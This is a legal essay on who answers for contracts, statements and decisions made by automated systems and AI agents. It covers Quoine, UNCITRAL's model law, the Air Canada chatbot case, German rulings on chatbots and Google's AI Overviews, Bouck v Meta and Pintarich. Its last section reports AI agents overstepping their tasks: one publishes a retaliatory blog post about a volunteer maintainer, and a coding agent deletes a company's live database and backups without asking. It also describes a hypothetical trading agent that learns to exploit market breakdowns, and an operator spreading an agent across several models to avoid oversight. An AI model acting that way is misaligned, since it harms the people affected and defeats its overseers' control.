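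Legislation later confirmed the basic rule. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person who would be bound. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or of the terms. The Act also lets an individual undo a mistake, such as ordering 100 books instead of 10, if the program he was dealing with gave him no chance to correct it and he reports the error promptly. This provision would not have helped Pulsar, since nobody there typed anything wrong.

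These statutes prevent a company from escaping a contract merely because a machine made it, but they provide much less guidance on what the company knew. The Uniform Act's drafters foresaw software that learns from experience and changes its own instructions, but their commentary leaves it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tried to go further in its model law on automated contracting, adopted in July 2024. Under article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person can't disown the action solely because it was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) also treats automated systems as tools, and lists factors that may identify the user, including who deployed the system, who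 controlled its settings and who benefited. When a business relies on another company's software, considering these factors is more helpful than asking who wrote the program.

The drafters also considered a rule about the user's state of mind but left the matter to judges, because contract law requires knowledge or intention in too many different ways. Instead they included an optional rule, article 8, on unexpected actions. Under UNCITRAL's wording, the other party may not rely on an automated action if the person bound by it could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that that person did not expect it.

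Article 8 might have changed the result in *Quoine*. Pulsar did not expect to buy ether at 10 bitcoin, but Quoine's published risk statement had warned customers that they might have to trade at a very unfavourable price in a thin market, so a judge could find that Pulsar should have expected it. Article 8 also does not specify when the other party must have known. If knowledge the next morning is enough, Boonen's email settles the point against B2C2, but if the judge looks only at the night of the trades, the difficulty about timing remains.

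A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that a new Commonwealth text is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's recent model laws, including this one.

### A pricing strategy that nobody wrote

Suppose B2C2 replaces Boonen's program with an AI agent that learns from its own trading. Its developer tells it to make as much money as it can, and limits how much of each currency it may hold. After some months the agent finds that when orders run low, the exchange makes borrowers buy ether at any price. It starts to withdraw its normal orders at such times, which worsens the shortage, and then offers ether at 10 bitcoin. Nobody at B2C2 chose this strategy or knows about it. Then the Quoter fails, and Pulsar's account buys 300 ether.

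There is probably still a contract. The two systems exchanged an offer and an acceptance, and under rules like UNCITRAL's article 7, the agent's actions can be attributed to B2C2 even though they were a surprise. The *Quoine* judgment leaves a little doubt, because the majority wrote that the parties accepted what their algorithms did at least while it was within the "programmed parameters". A lawyer could argue that a strategy nobody programmed falls outside those parameters, but B2C2's agent stayed within the only limits it had. Pulsar's mistake is the same as before.

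The reasoning fails when the court looks for B2C2's knowledge. In the real case, the judges could ask the person who set the price of 10 bitcoin why he chose it. Here, no person set the price. The developer can explain why she told the agent to make money, but not why it withdrew its orders that night, because she didn't make that decision. On the majority's test, she did not know that only mistaken traders would accept the offer, and she was not trying to exploit them.

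Quoine accused Boonen of designing his program to profit from a breakdown. If he had, B2C2 would probably have lost. When the learning agent does the same thing, B2C2 keeps the money because no human had the idea. This brings back the immunity that Low and Mik warned about, and it gives firms more protection the less they understand their software.

Thorley limited his answer to deterministic programs, and remarked that the law would have to develop for artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own". But determinism is not quite the right dividing line, because a trained AI model with fixed settings can give the same price for the same market data every time even if no one could have said beforehand what that price would be. A simple program that picks at random between two prices is not deterministic, yet its programmer knows exactly what it might offer. The Singapore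 judges could rely on Boonen's knowledge because he had chosen the program's response, and not merely because the program would repeat it.

Existing law can fill part of the gap. If B2C2's staff notice a huge profit on Monday, find out how the agent made it and leave the agent running, they have the relevant knowledge for Tuesday's trades. Deliberately refusing to look would also count as knowledge, but only if they already suspected something. Neither rule covers the first night's trades. A judge might say that a careful developer should have known that an agent told only to make money could learn to exploit breakdowns. In Singapore that is not enough by itself, because equity also requires unconscionable conduct, which *Digilandmall.com* bases on what the person actually knew.

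A court that accepted the idea of functional intention might infer it from the agent withdrawing its orders just before raising its price. Mance's test is simpler because it doesn't depend on who designed the strategy or why, since any reasonable trader who saw the 10-bitcoin trades would recognise an error. Article 8 has a similar advantage, because it depends on what B2C2 could reasonably be expected to have known and does not also require bad behaviour. But it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and exchange terms that make every filled order irreversible may count as such an agreement.

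A learning agent can also hurt its own user. Suppose B2C2's agent offered ether at a hundredth of the market price. If a human trader accepted, the old doctrine would work well, because the trader saw the price and probably knew it was wrong. If another firm's learning agent accepted, the court would again find no person who knew about the trade when it happened, and this time B2C2 would be asking for its money back.

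## Air Canada's chatbot, Google's AI summaries and whose statement it is

The programs in *Quoine* exchanged prices, but many companies now use software to answer customers' questions. When an answer is false, a court may have to decide who made the statement.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver, and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the journey. Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions and applied for a refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used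 "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. He found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it.

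Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another.

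The airline did not explain its argument, which some legislatures have since ruled out by statute. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work.

The small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and it gives little guidance on how careful a company has to be. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers did not have to consider what testing would have been enough. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could still argue that it was not negligent.

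### A clinic that blamed its chatbot's autonomy

In May 2026, a German court dealt with a more developed version of the airline's argument. Two doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick" ran a cosmetic treatment business with a chatbot on its website. When someone asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed the specialist training, and a consumer association sued.

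The business argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided what it would answer. It also said the chatbot had learned only from the business's own texts, which contained no such error. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the false answers were the business's own commercial conduct even if this was true. The business had decided to put the chatbot on its website and could limit what it told people. The judges pointed out that the business had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

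DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the case as consistent with *Moffatt* and notes that the court refused to regard the chatbot as a third party. The refusal mattered because a German business that merely gives others an opportunity to break the rules is liable only if it fails to take reasonable precautions. The Hamm judges thought the business would have lost on that basis too, since anyone considering cosmetic surgery might ask about the doctors' qualifications.

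The ease of the repair is weaker evidence of control than the judges suggested, because blocking a known error is much easier than predicting it. The business should have expected a question about qualifications, but nobody can list every question customers might ask. The judges also left open whether the result would change if a user provoked a false answer with a loaded question.

### Google's snippets and Google's summaries

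An airline can check its own refund policy and a clinic knows its doctors' qualifications, but a search engine mostly shows what strangers have written about other people. Courts have been more lenient with search engines. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a company that sold distance-learning courses sued Google in the English High Court because its search results included a snippet from an online forum that called the company's courses a scam. Mr Justice Eady held that Google had not published the snippet but had only facilitated the search, since a user had typed the search terms and software had found the matching words without any human input from Google.

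Eady relied on the facts that nobody at Google had chosen the words and that somebody else had written them. An AI-generated summary can contain words that nobody at Google chose and nobody else wrote.

That happened to a Munich publishing house in January 2026. When a user began typing the name of its online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google then displayed an "AI Overview", a summary written by a language model, above the usual links. It began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices, including luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. A second overview accused it of billing people on the basis of phone calls that had never taken place. The software had confused the publisher with unrelated businesses. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

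On 28 May, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026). The same court had earlier held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect interference with someone's rights. Courts had treated search engines as indirect interferers, liable only after someone told them about an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated Google as a direct interferer. Its overview presented an answer in its own words and under its own headings, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

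Google argued that it only displayed other people's information. The judges replied that the leniency towards search engines had two justifications, and that neither applied to its summaries. First, the internet would be unusable without search results, but people can manage without a summary above them. Second, a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds and can't easily check their claims, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages it used.

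Google also said that users could follow the links and knew that AI makes mistakes. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can be defamatory even if the article corrects it. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every answer. The disputed text had disappeared, but this did not help Google because the software might generate it again.

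The most important argument for holding Google directly liable was that the publisher might otherwise have no remedy against anybody. It couldn't sue the websites over accusations that appeared only in the overview, and a rule that made Google liable only for obvious violations might not cover a false claim that took some research to disprove.

The ruling is narrower than some accounts make it sound. The judges granted an interim injunction, which requires no fault, and awarded no damages. They thought Google's duty to check a summary might begin only when someone complained, but did not need to decide this because the publisher had complained twice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship, because the judges expected Google to investigate even when the violation was not obvious.

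The judges also had to consider Google's freedom of expression, since they classified some of the accusations as opinions. They gave it little weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction, so the overview was mainly part of Google's commercial activity. They could still hold Google responsible for the text as its own statement, because they based responsibility on control of the system, while freedom of opinion mainly protects people who believe something and want to express it.

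Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). But this overview connected the publisher with the unrelated businesses, and none of the linked pages did. An interim case like this cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, even if Google appeals. The judges in the Hamm case gave permission to appeal, so that case can reach it.

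### Berlin's different answer

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different conclusion about the same Google feature. A perfume company complained that AI Overviews named its brands while recommending cheaper "scent twins" and linking to their sellers. The court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reports that the judges emphasised that the text stayed close to the ordinary search results and that every statement linked to one of them.

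Vetrugno sees the German courts as converging, and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as well as Munich, but does not mention Berlin. The firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that search engines have always used automated processes to rank and present information, so it is not obvious that writing in full sentences should make Google responsible for the content.

SKW Schwarz thinks the two decisions can be reconciled, since one overview added new accusations and the other mostly repeated what was on the linked pages. The different legal claims also help reconcile them, because a trademark claim depends on whether Google was promoting goods, not on whether it said something false about somebody. But the Munich judges went further and held Google responsible even for claims that may have originated in customers' reviews, such as the claim that the publisher ignored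 letters, because Google had reworded them. Suppose a blog falsely accuses a plumber of fraud and an AI summary accurately repeats the accusation in new words. Google would probably have made the accusation itself under the Munich reasoning, but a court that treated the summary as a way of presenting search results would probably attribute it to the blogger.

### Advertisements that Meta helped to write

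In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects a website's operator from liability for information that someone else provides. It does not cover information that the operator is even partly responsible for creating or developing. The Ninth Circuit tests this by asking whether the operator contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

*Bouck v. Meta* tested this rule on advertisements that Meta's own AI had helped to write. Swindlers bought Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which well-known financiers appeared to offer stock tips. People who responded joined WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers persuaded them to buy shares in China Liberal Education, a small Chinese company. The swindlers' partners were secretly selling 240 million of its shares. The price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents, and the victims say they lost more than $300 million.

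They sued Meta, which owns all three services, and their case relied heavily on Advantage+ Creative, a tool whose generative AI can produce new text and images for an advertiser's message. Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes a test by a Reuters journalist who requested an advertisement asking whether people were interested in 10 per cent weekly returns. The tool added the question "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system", neither of which the journalist had supplied.

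In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the swindlers' request, but wrote that it "is still the creation of Meta", as quoted in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which financial professionals complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent ads showing their faces. Section 230 applied there because the swindlers had chosen the content and Meta had only helped it reach more people.

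The two rulings distinguish fairly clearly between distributing a lie and helping to compose one. The test is whether the added material contributes to the illegality, so not every change by an AI tool should count. If a swindler writes that investors will earn 10 per cent a week and Meta's tool corrects his spelling, Meta has added nothing fraudulent. But if the tool adds that the system is "proven", it has supplied a second false claim. The judges in *MP3tunes* made a similar comparison when they held the company responsible for album covers that its customers had not requested.

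Seeborg's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) dismissed the victims' case in June under a federal statute that bars large state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying certain securities. The victims had avoided section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but that argument brought their case within the securities statute. They may sue again under federal securities law, though that is doubtful, according to Eric Goldman's blog. Investors in two related cases have appealed against similar dismissals, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026). The June order did not reverse Seeborg's view of section 230, but he had only assumed that the victims' allegations were true. No court has found that Meta's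 tool wrote the advertisements that deceived them.

### Lies that no person noticed

A court can attribute a statement to a company without deciding what the company knew. The Munich publisher did not need to prove knowledge, and Moffatt needed to prove only carelessness. But the victims in *Bouck* accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud, which in California requires actual knowledge of the wrong.

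Meta had screened the advertisements before they appeared. Seeborg thought they were so absurd that even a quick look would have raised suspicion, and said a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent. Meta argued that software did the screening, so nobody had looked. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software and could not use that choice to claim ignorance.

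Eric Goldman's blog criticises Seeborg for deciding so quickly when a machine can be said to know something. Tushnet's blog objects that Meta lacked specific knowledge, and that the ruling treats a company with automated screening worse than one with none. The objection is serious because a court should not give companies a reason to stop looking for fraud. But Seeborg also reasoned that Meta might have acquired the knowledge when a swindler asked its tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and huge returns, and this second ground does not depend on screening.

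Both grounds differ from the approach in *Quoine*, where the judges looked for a human whose knowledge they could attribute to the company. Under that approach, a court would ask what Meta's engineers and managers knew. They knew that fraud was common on Meta's services, but perhaps not that these particular advertisements were fraudulent.

If a court reasoned as the Hamm judges did, the office purchasing agent's false declaration that its company was a charity would be the company's own statement, because the company chose to use the agent and could restrict it. To prove deceit, though, the seller would normally have to show that the company knew the declaration was false or did not care whether it was true. The agent had access to records showing that the company was an ordinary business. A court might treat that information as the company's knowledge under Seeborg's reasoning, but probably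 would not under the reasoning in *Quoine*, because nobody at the company knew about the declaration.

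## Pintarich and whether an automated letter is a decision

Courts have generally held companies to what their chatbots tell customers. But an official letter may have no legal effect under a statute unless an official has decided something. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to forgive most of the interest on a tax debt. The court held, by two judges to one, that the tax office had not decided to forgive the interest, because no official had reached that conclusion.

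### A payout figure of $839,115.43

Joe Pintarich had failed to file tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to remit (cancel) all the interest. The law allowed the Commissioner of Taxation to do this only if satisfied that certain conditions were met, such as special circumstances that made it fair. The Commissioner had delegated the power, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

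Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December and understood their agreement differently. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for the terms in writing so that he could show them to his bank.

On 8 December the office sent a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter said the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, and that this "payout figure" included estimated interest up to that date. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax and about $318,000 less than the whole debt. Celantano had typed some details into one of the office's hundreds of template letters, and the system had generated the letter and sent it from another location. He had not read it, and at the trial he couldn't explain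 how the sentence about interest had got into it.

Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him the money, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the office refused most of his request and demanded another $344,604.90 within 14 days. It later said it had sent the December letter in error. In May 2016 it remitted part of the interest, giving the misleading letter as one of its reasons. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the December letter had already remitted nearly all the interest and that the office could not use the same power again to reach a different result.

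### The two elements of a decision

The trial judge thought the payout figure covered only the tax and the interest that would build up before the payment date. But all three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole account.

Pintarich still lost. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an "objective manifestation" of that conclusion. Even if the letter was an outward sign of a decision, there was no conclusion behind it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but he had not decided anything about the interest, and nobody else was considering the request. Celantano mistakenly believed that he needed a senior officer's approval to remit more than $75,000. His legal authority had no limit, but his belief helped to explain why he had not made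 a decision.

The majority took their test from *Semunigus*, a refugee case. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry staff, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. The judges had to determine whether the decision was already final. The member had plainly reached a conclusion, so only the outward step was in dispute. The majority in *Pintarich* acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply the whole test.

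The majority also had to explain *Polo Enterprises*, in which two organisers wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The court held that the local council, by granting one permit, had also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had considered refusing it. The majority in *Pintarich* said those facts were unusual, and accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue.

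Given this concession, *Pintarich* does not establish that a court has nothing to review after an automated refusal. New Zealand's Court of Appeal has since considered a similar argument in a case about errors in a computer-generated criminal record. The lower court had called the process "essentially mechanical" and outside judicial review. According to Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review*, the appeal judges doubted this, observing that the computer systems ran under the authority of the Ministry of Justice. They did not have to settle the point because officials had already corrected the errors.

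### No decision to hold the state to

If Celantano had considered the request, misunderstood the law and sent the same letter, he would have made a decision, and the tax office would have needed to show that the decision was legally invalid. Because he had not considered the request, the office had no decision to undo. On this reasoning, a letter binds the state less if the official responsible gave it no thought.

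The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair and that people might not be able to rely on letters from government agencies. They expected such cases to be rare and said that an agency would usually need evidence to disown a letter. But much of that evidence comes from officials describing their own thoughts. Neither Pintarich nor his bank could have checked what Celantano was thinking before relying on the letter.

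In principle the test can also help a citizen. If a penalty was imposed by template and no official had decided on it, the recipient could argue that he owed nothing. But he would first have to find out that nobody had decided, and the agency would hold the records.

A private company would have found it harder to disown the letter. The judges in *Quoine* enforced trades that no human had reviewed, and State Farm could not disown an insurance policy that its computer had reinstated. At Pintarich's appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to rely on contract or on estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. He did, but all three judges ruled that it was too late to raise either argument, because the tax office might have called different evidence at the trial. The case therefore leaves open whether contract or estoppel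 could have bound the state.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr thought Celantano had made a decision, although not the one he intended. Kerr imagined an official who dictates a letter, receives a typed version containing a mistake, and signs it without checking. That official could not later say that he had decided nothing. Kerr added that a court's order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge meant, and that the judge must use a recognised procedure to correct it.

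Kerr would have asked whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. If a dog catcher sent out a tax demand, people could safely ignore it. But Celantano had the authority to remit the interest and was doing his job. Kerr wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. For the same reason, he doubted that cases like this would stay rare.

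The majority's best argument is that the statute allowed the Commissioner to remit interest only if satisfied that there was a good reason, and nobody had been satisfied of that. Kerr's approach could cost the public $318,000 because an official failed to read a letter. But it would not make every error permanent, because Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as void and make it again. The tax office chose not to rely on that rule. If it had, the judges would have examined whether the decision had a legal defect, which is easier to test than an official's memory of what he was thinking.

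### Treating a computer's output as an official's decision

Parliament can avoid the problem by declaring that a program's output counts as somebody's decision. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which does this for the agency that registers business names. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report that by 2024 Australian federal Acts contained 46 provisions that let computers make decisions. They complain that Parliament added them one at a time and without consistent safeguards.

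The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now has a standard approach. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises that a computer system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision, and that the statute should nominate, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility. The statute typically provides that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" that person. This supplies what was missing in *Pintarich*, because nobody has to prove what the nominated person was thinking.

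The most ambitious example so far concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The agency that runs it processes more than 660,000 claims a day. The NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026) records that on 19 August 2026 Parliament passed a bill that, among other things, lets the agency automate more of this work. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive may arrange for a program to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form "a state of mind". The law then treats the program's action "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own.

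Parliament has allowed programs to make judgements of this kind without declaring that computers have minds. The chief executive must first issue a written instrument that lists particular circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. The answer might be yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, and no if E, F, G or H is. Any other case goes to a human. A program must also be able to establish the circumstances objectively. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that it arrived in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but a program can check whether the claim arrived in time by comparing two dates.

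The human thinking therefore takes place in advance, when the chief executive approves the rules, much as the programmer's did in *Quoine*.

Brennan and colleagues object that explicit permission to automate discretion is, to their knowledge, unprecedented in Australian law, and that fixed categories are poorly suited to disabled people's varied needs. They also criticise the arrangements for correcting mistakes. The chief executive can replace a program's decision that is not "correct or preferable" and can backdate the replacement, but cannot delegate this power to staff and does not have to consider requests for correction. The government responds that people keep whatever rights of review they would have had against a human decision.

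These provisions might not have helped Pintarich. They apply to programs that the chief executive has arranged to take administrative action, and according to the memorandum, a program needs no such authority if it only assists an official or sends a notice. Celantano's template system was probably of this kind, since it was meant to produce letters rather than make decisions. A similar letter from the disability agency could fall outside the new rule, and the court would then apply the majority's test. Even a decision that the law treated as the chief executive's could be replaced later, though the agency could not deny that it had been made.

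### Plans for a general law

Australia still has no general statute on automated government decisions. In 2023 a royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended that the government consider one. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it included a framework for automated decisions among its AI safety priorities, as Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. On 7 September the MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation and would let humans override the result. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health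 care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website.

A narrower bill concerns a tool that assesses what care older people need. Human assessors interview the applicant but must accept the tool's result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Senate has voted to make the tool support the assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it, but that the lower house had not passed the bill by July. Under the majority's test, it is hard to say that an assessor has reached a conclusion if she could not have reached a different one. An applicant could argue that nobody has decided his case, although a court might reply that the statute only required the assessor to apply the tool.

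### If an AI agent weighs the evidence

Older government systems do not weigh evidence in any real sense. In *iDecide*, a 2019 speech, Justice Perry of the Federal Court compared their users to sheep being herded through a pen, because each answer closes off some of the pre-programmed paths. An AI agent could do much more. Suppose the tax office tells one to handle requests to remit interest. It reads the letter from Pintarich's accountant, checks the records of his divorce, compares his case with earlier ones and finds special circumstances. It then writes to tell him that he no longer owes the $318,000, without any official having seen the file.

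The trial judge in *Pintarich* said that a decision required "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", and the agent has arguably done all three. Official guidance quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* refers to automated tools that "predict and deliberate". But the majority looked for a conclusion reached by the Deputy Commissioner or a delegate, and an AI agent is neither. Unless a statute says otherwise, the agent's letter would have no more effect than Celantano's accidental one, however carefully the agent reasoned.

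A senior official's choice to use the agent would probably not count as a decision on Pintarich's request, though the tax office might argue that it does. The official reached a conclusion about how to handle requests in general, but not about his. The majority held that even his extra time to pay and his interest each needed their own conclusion.

Under Kerr's approach, the agent's letter would fairly easily count as a decision, because the agency gave the agent this job and the letter looks official. The approach is harder to apply if the agent was only supposed to acknowledge requests and granted one anyway. The letter would look the same to Pintarich and his bank, but granting requests would not be part of the agency's normal use of the agent, and the agent would have no more authority to grant them than the dog catcher. Kerr did not have to choose between appearance and authority, because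 Celantano's letter had both.

Even if the new disability provisions applied to tax, they would not authorise either agent. A program cannot simply look up whether somebody's circumstances are "special", so the request would have to go to a human. It is less clear what would happen if an agent ignored the approved rules and sent a decision. The law attributes a program's action to the chief executive if the program acts under the chief executive's arrangement, and an agency could argue that a forbidden step fell outside that arrangement. If a court agreed, the rule would not apply in the cases where people most need someone to answer for the agent. UNCITRAL's rule against disowning unexpected actions deals with this more directly, but only for contracts.

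## Agents that went beyond their instructions

An AI agent that cancels a tax debt on its own is still hypothetical, but in 2026 real agents took other steps that nobody had ordered. They attacked a stranger in a blog post, deleted a company's records and broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with their task.

Earlier disputes provide three tests to try on these incidents. The button test, from *Cartoon Network*, depends on who gave the machine its command. The purpose-built test depends on whether somebody designed the system to produce the forbidden result, as MP3tunes did with its album covers. The programmer's-knowledge test, from *Quoine*, depends on what the programmer knew and intended.

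### A blog post about a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent with an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted a small speed improvement to the library. Willison (2026) notes that the change answered a request labelled "Good first issue". PC Gamer reports that Shambaugh closed the submission because the request was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

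The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation, and Ars Technica then added to it. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the site's coverage of the story included quotations he had never given, and that the site later admitted AI had fabricated them.

The agent's operator eventually came forward in an anonymous message. According to Shambaugh's account of it, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between several companies' AI models so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh. To sue the operator, Shambaugh would first need a court to order a company to reveal the operator's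 name.

The button test works badly here. The operator's known command, given before Shambaugh had refused anything, was to contribute code. The last human action before the post was Shambaugh's click to close the request, but that click did not make him the publisher of a post attacking him.

The purpose-built test depends on the agent's standing instructions. An agent that retaliates against someone for rejecting its work closely resembles MP3tunes's cover-fetching software if its operator told it to retaliate against anyone who does so, but not if the operator asked only for bug fixes.

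In *Quoine*, the judges applied the programmer's-knowledge test to what the programmer learned up to the moment of the contract. The operator had probably never heard of Shambaugh when the blog post went up, and so looks innocent at that point. But a blog post keeps reaching readers while it stays online, and an operator who read it on the first day and left it up could hardly plead ignorance about the next five days.

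The German ruling on the cosmetic clinic's chatbot fits this case better than any of these tests. Like the clinic, the operator chose to use the system and could restrict it, so the post was the operator's own statement from the start. Shambaugh might still lose, because American defamation law generally protects opinions, and an accusation of prejudice often counts as one. Most of the evidence that the agent acted alone comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to say so.

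### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in its staging environment, a separate copy of a system where programmers try out changes. The agent found that its login details did not match what the system expected. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent, without stopping to ask for help, tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

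Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command from an AI coding agent to Railway deleted the volume holding PocketOS's live database, along with the database's backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and PocketOS was out of action for 30 hours. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists PocketOS's customers among those harmed. Some of them could not run their businesses without PocketOS.

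Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the companies around the model more than the model. He objected that Railway's system required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports. An access token with broad permissions had let the agent reach the live system from the test copy. Crane added that Railway had been encouraging customers to use coding agents. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, joined the online discussion and helped restore data within an hour, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), but his help was not an admission of liability.

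The agent read an error, guessed at its cause, used a stored token and deleted a volume. A programmer might do any of these things on an ordinary day. They were dangerous here because of the order in which the agent did them and where it did them.

The button test treats PocketOS as having deleted its own data, since someone there set the task. The Ninth Circuit's view in the Amazon case that an agent is its user's tool leads to the same legal conclusion. This is a sensible answer for a car rental company that lost its bookings, because it dealt with PocketOS and may never have heard of Cursor or Railway. But it doesn't help to divide the loss between PocketOS and its suppliers, which was Crane's real complaint.

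The judges in *MP3tunes* would have compared the order with the result. PocketOS asked for a routine job in a test copy and got a deletion in the live system, so whoever ran the agent might be responsible for the difference. However, MP3tunes's programmers had written an instruction to fetch covers, and probably no one at Cursor or Anthropic wrote one to delete customers' databases. Only Railway's product, which deleted a volume on command, plainly worked as designed. The purpose-built test therefore points to Railway, even though it had the least to do with the agent's choices.

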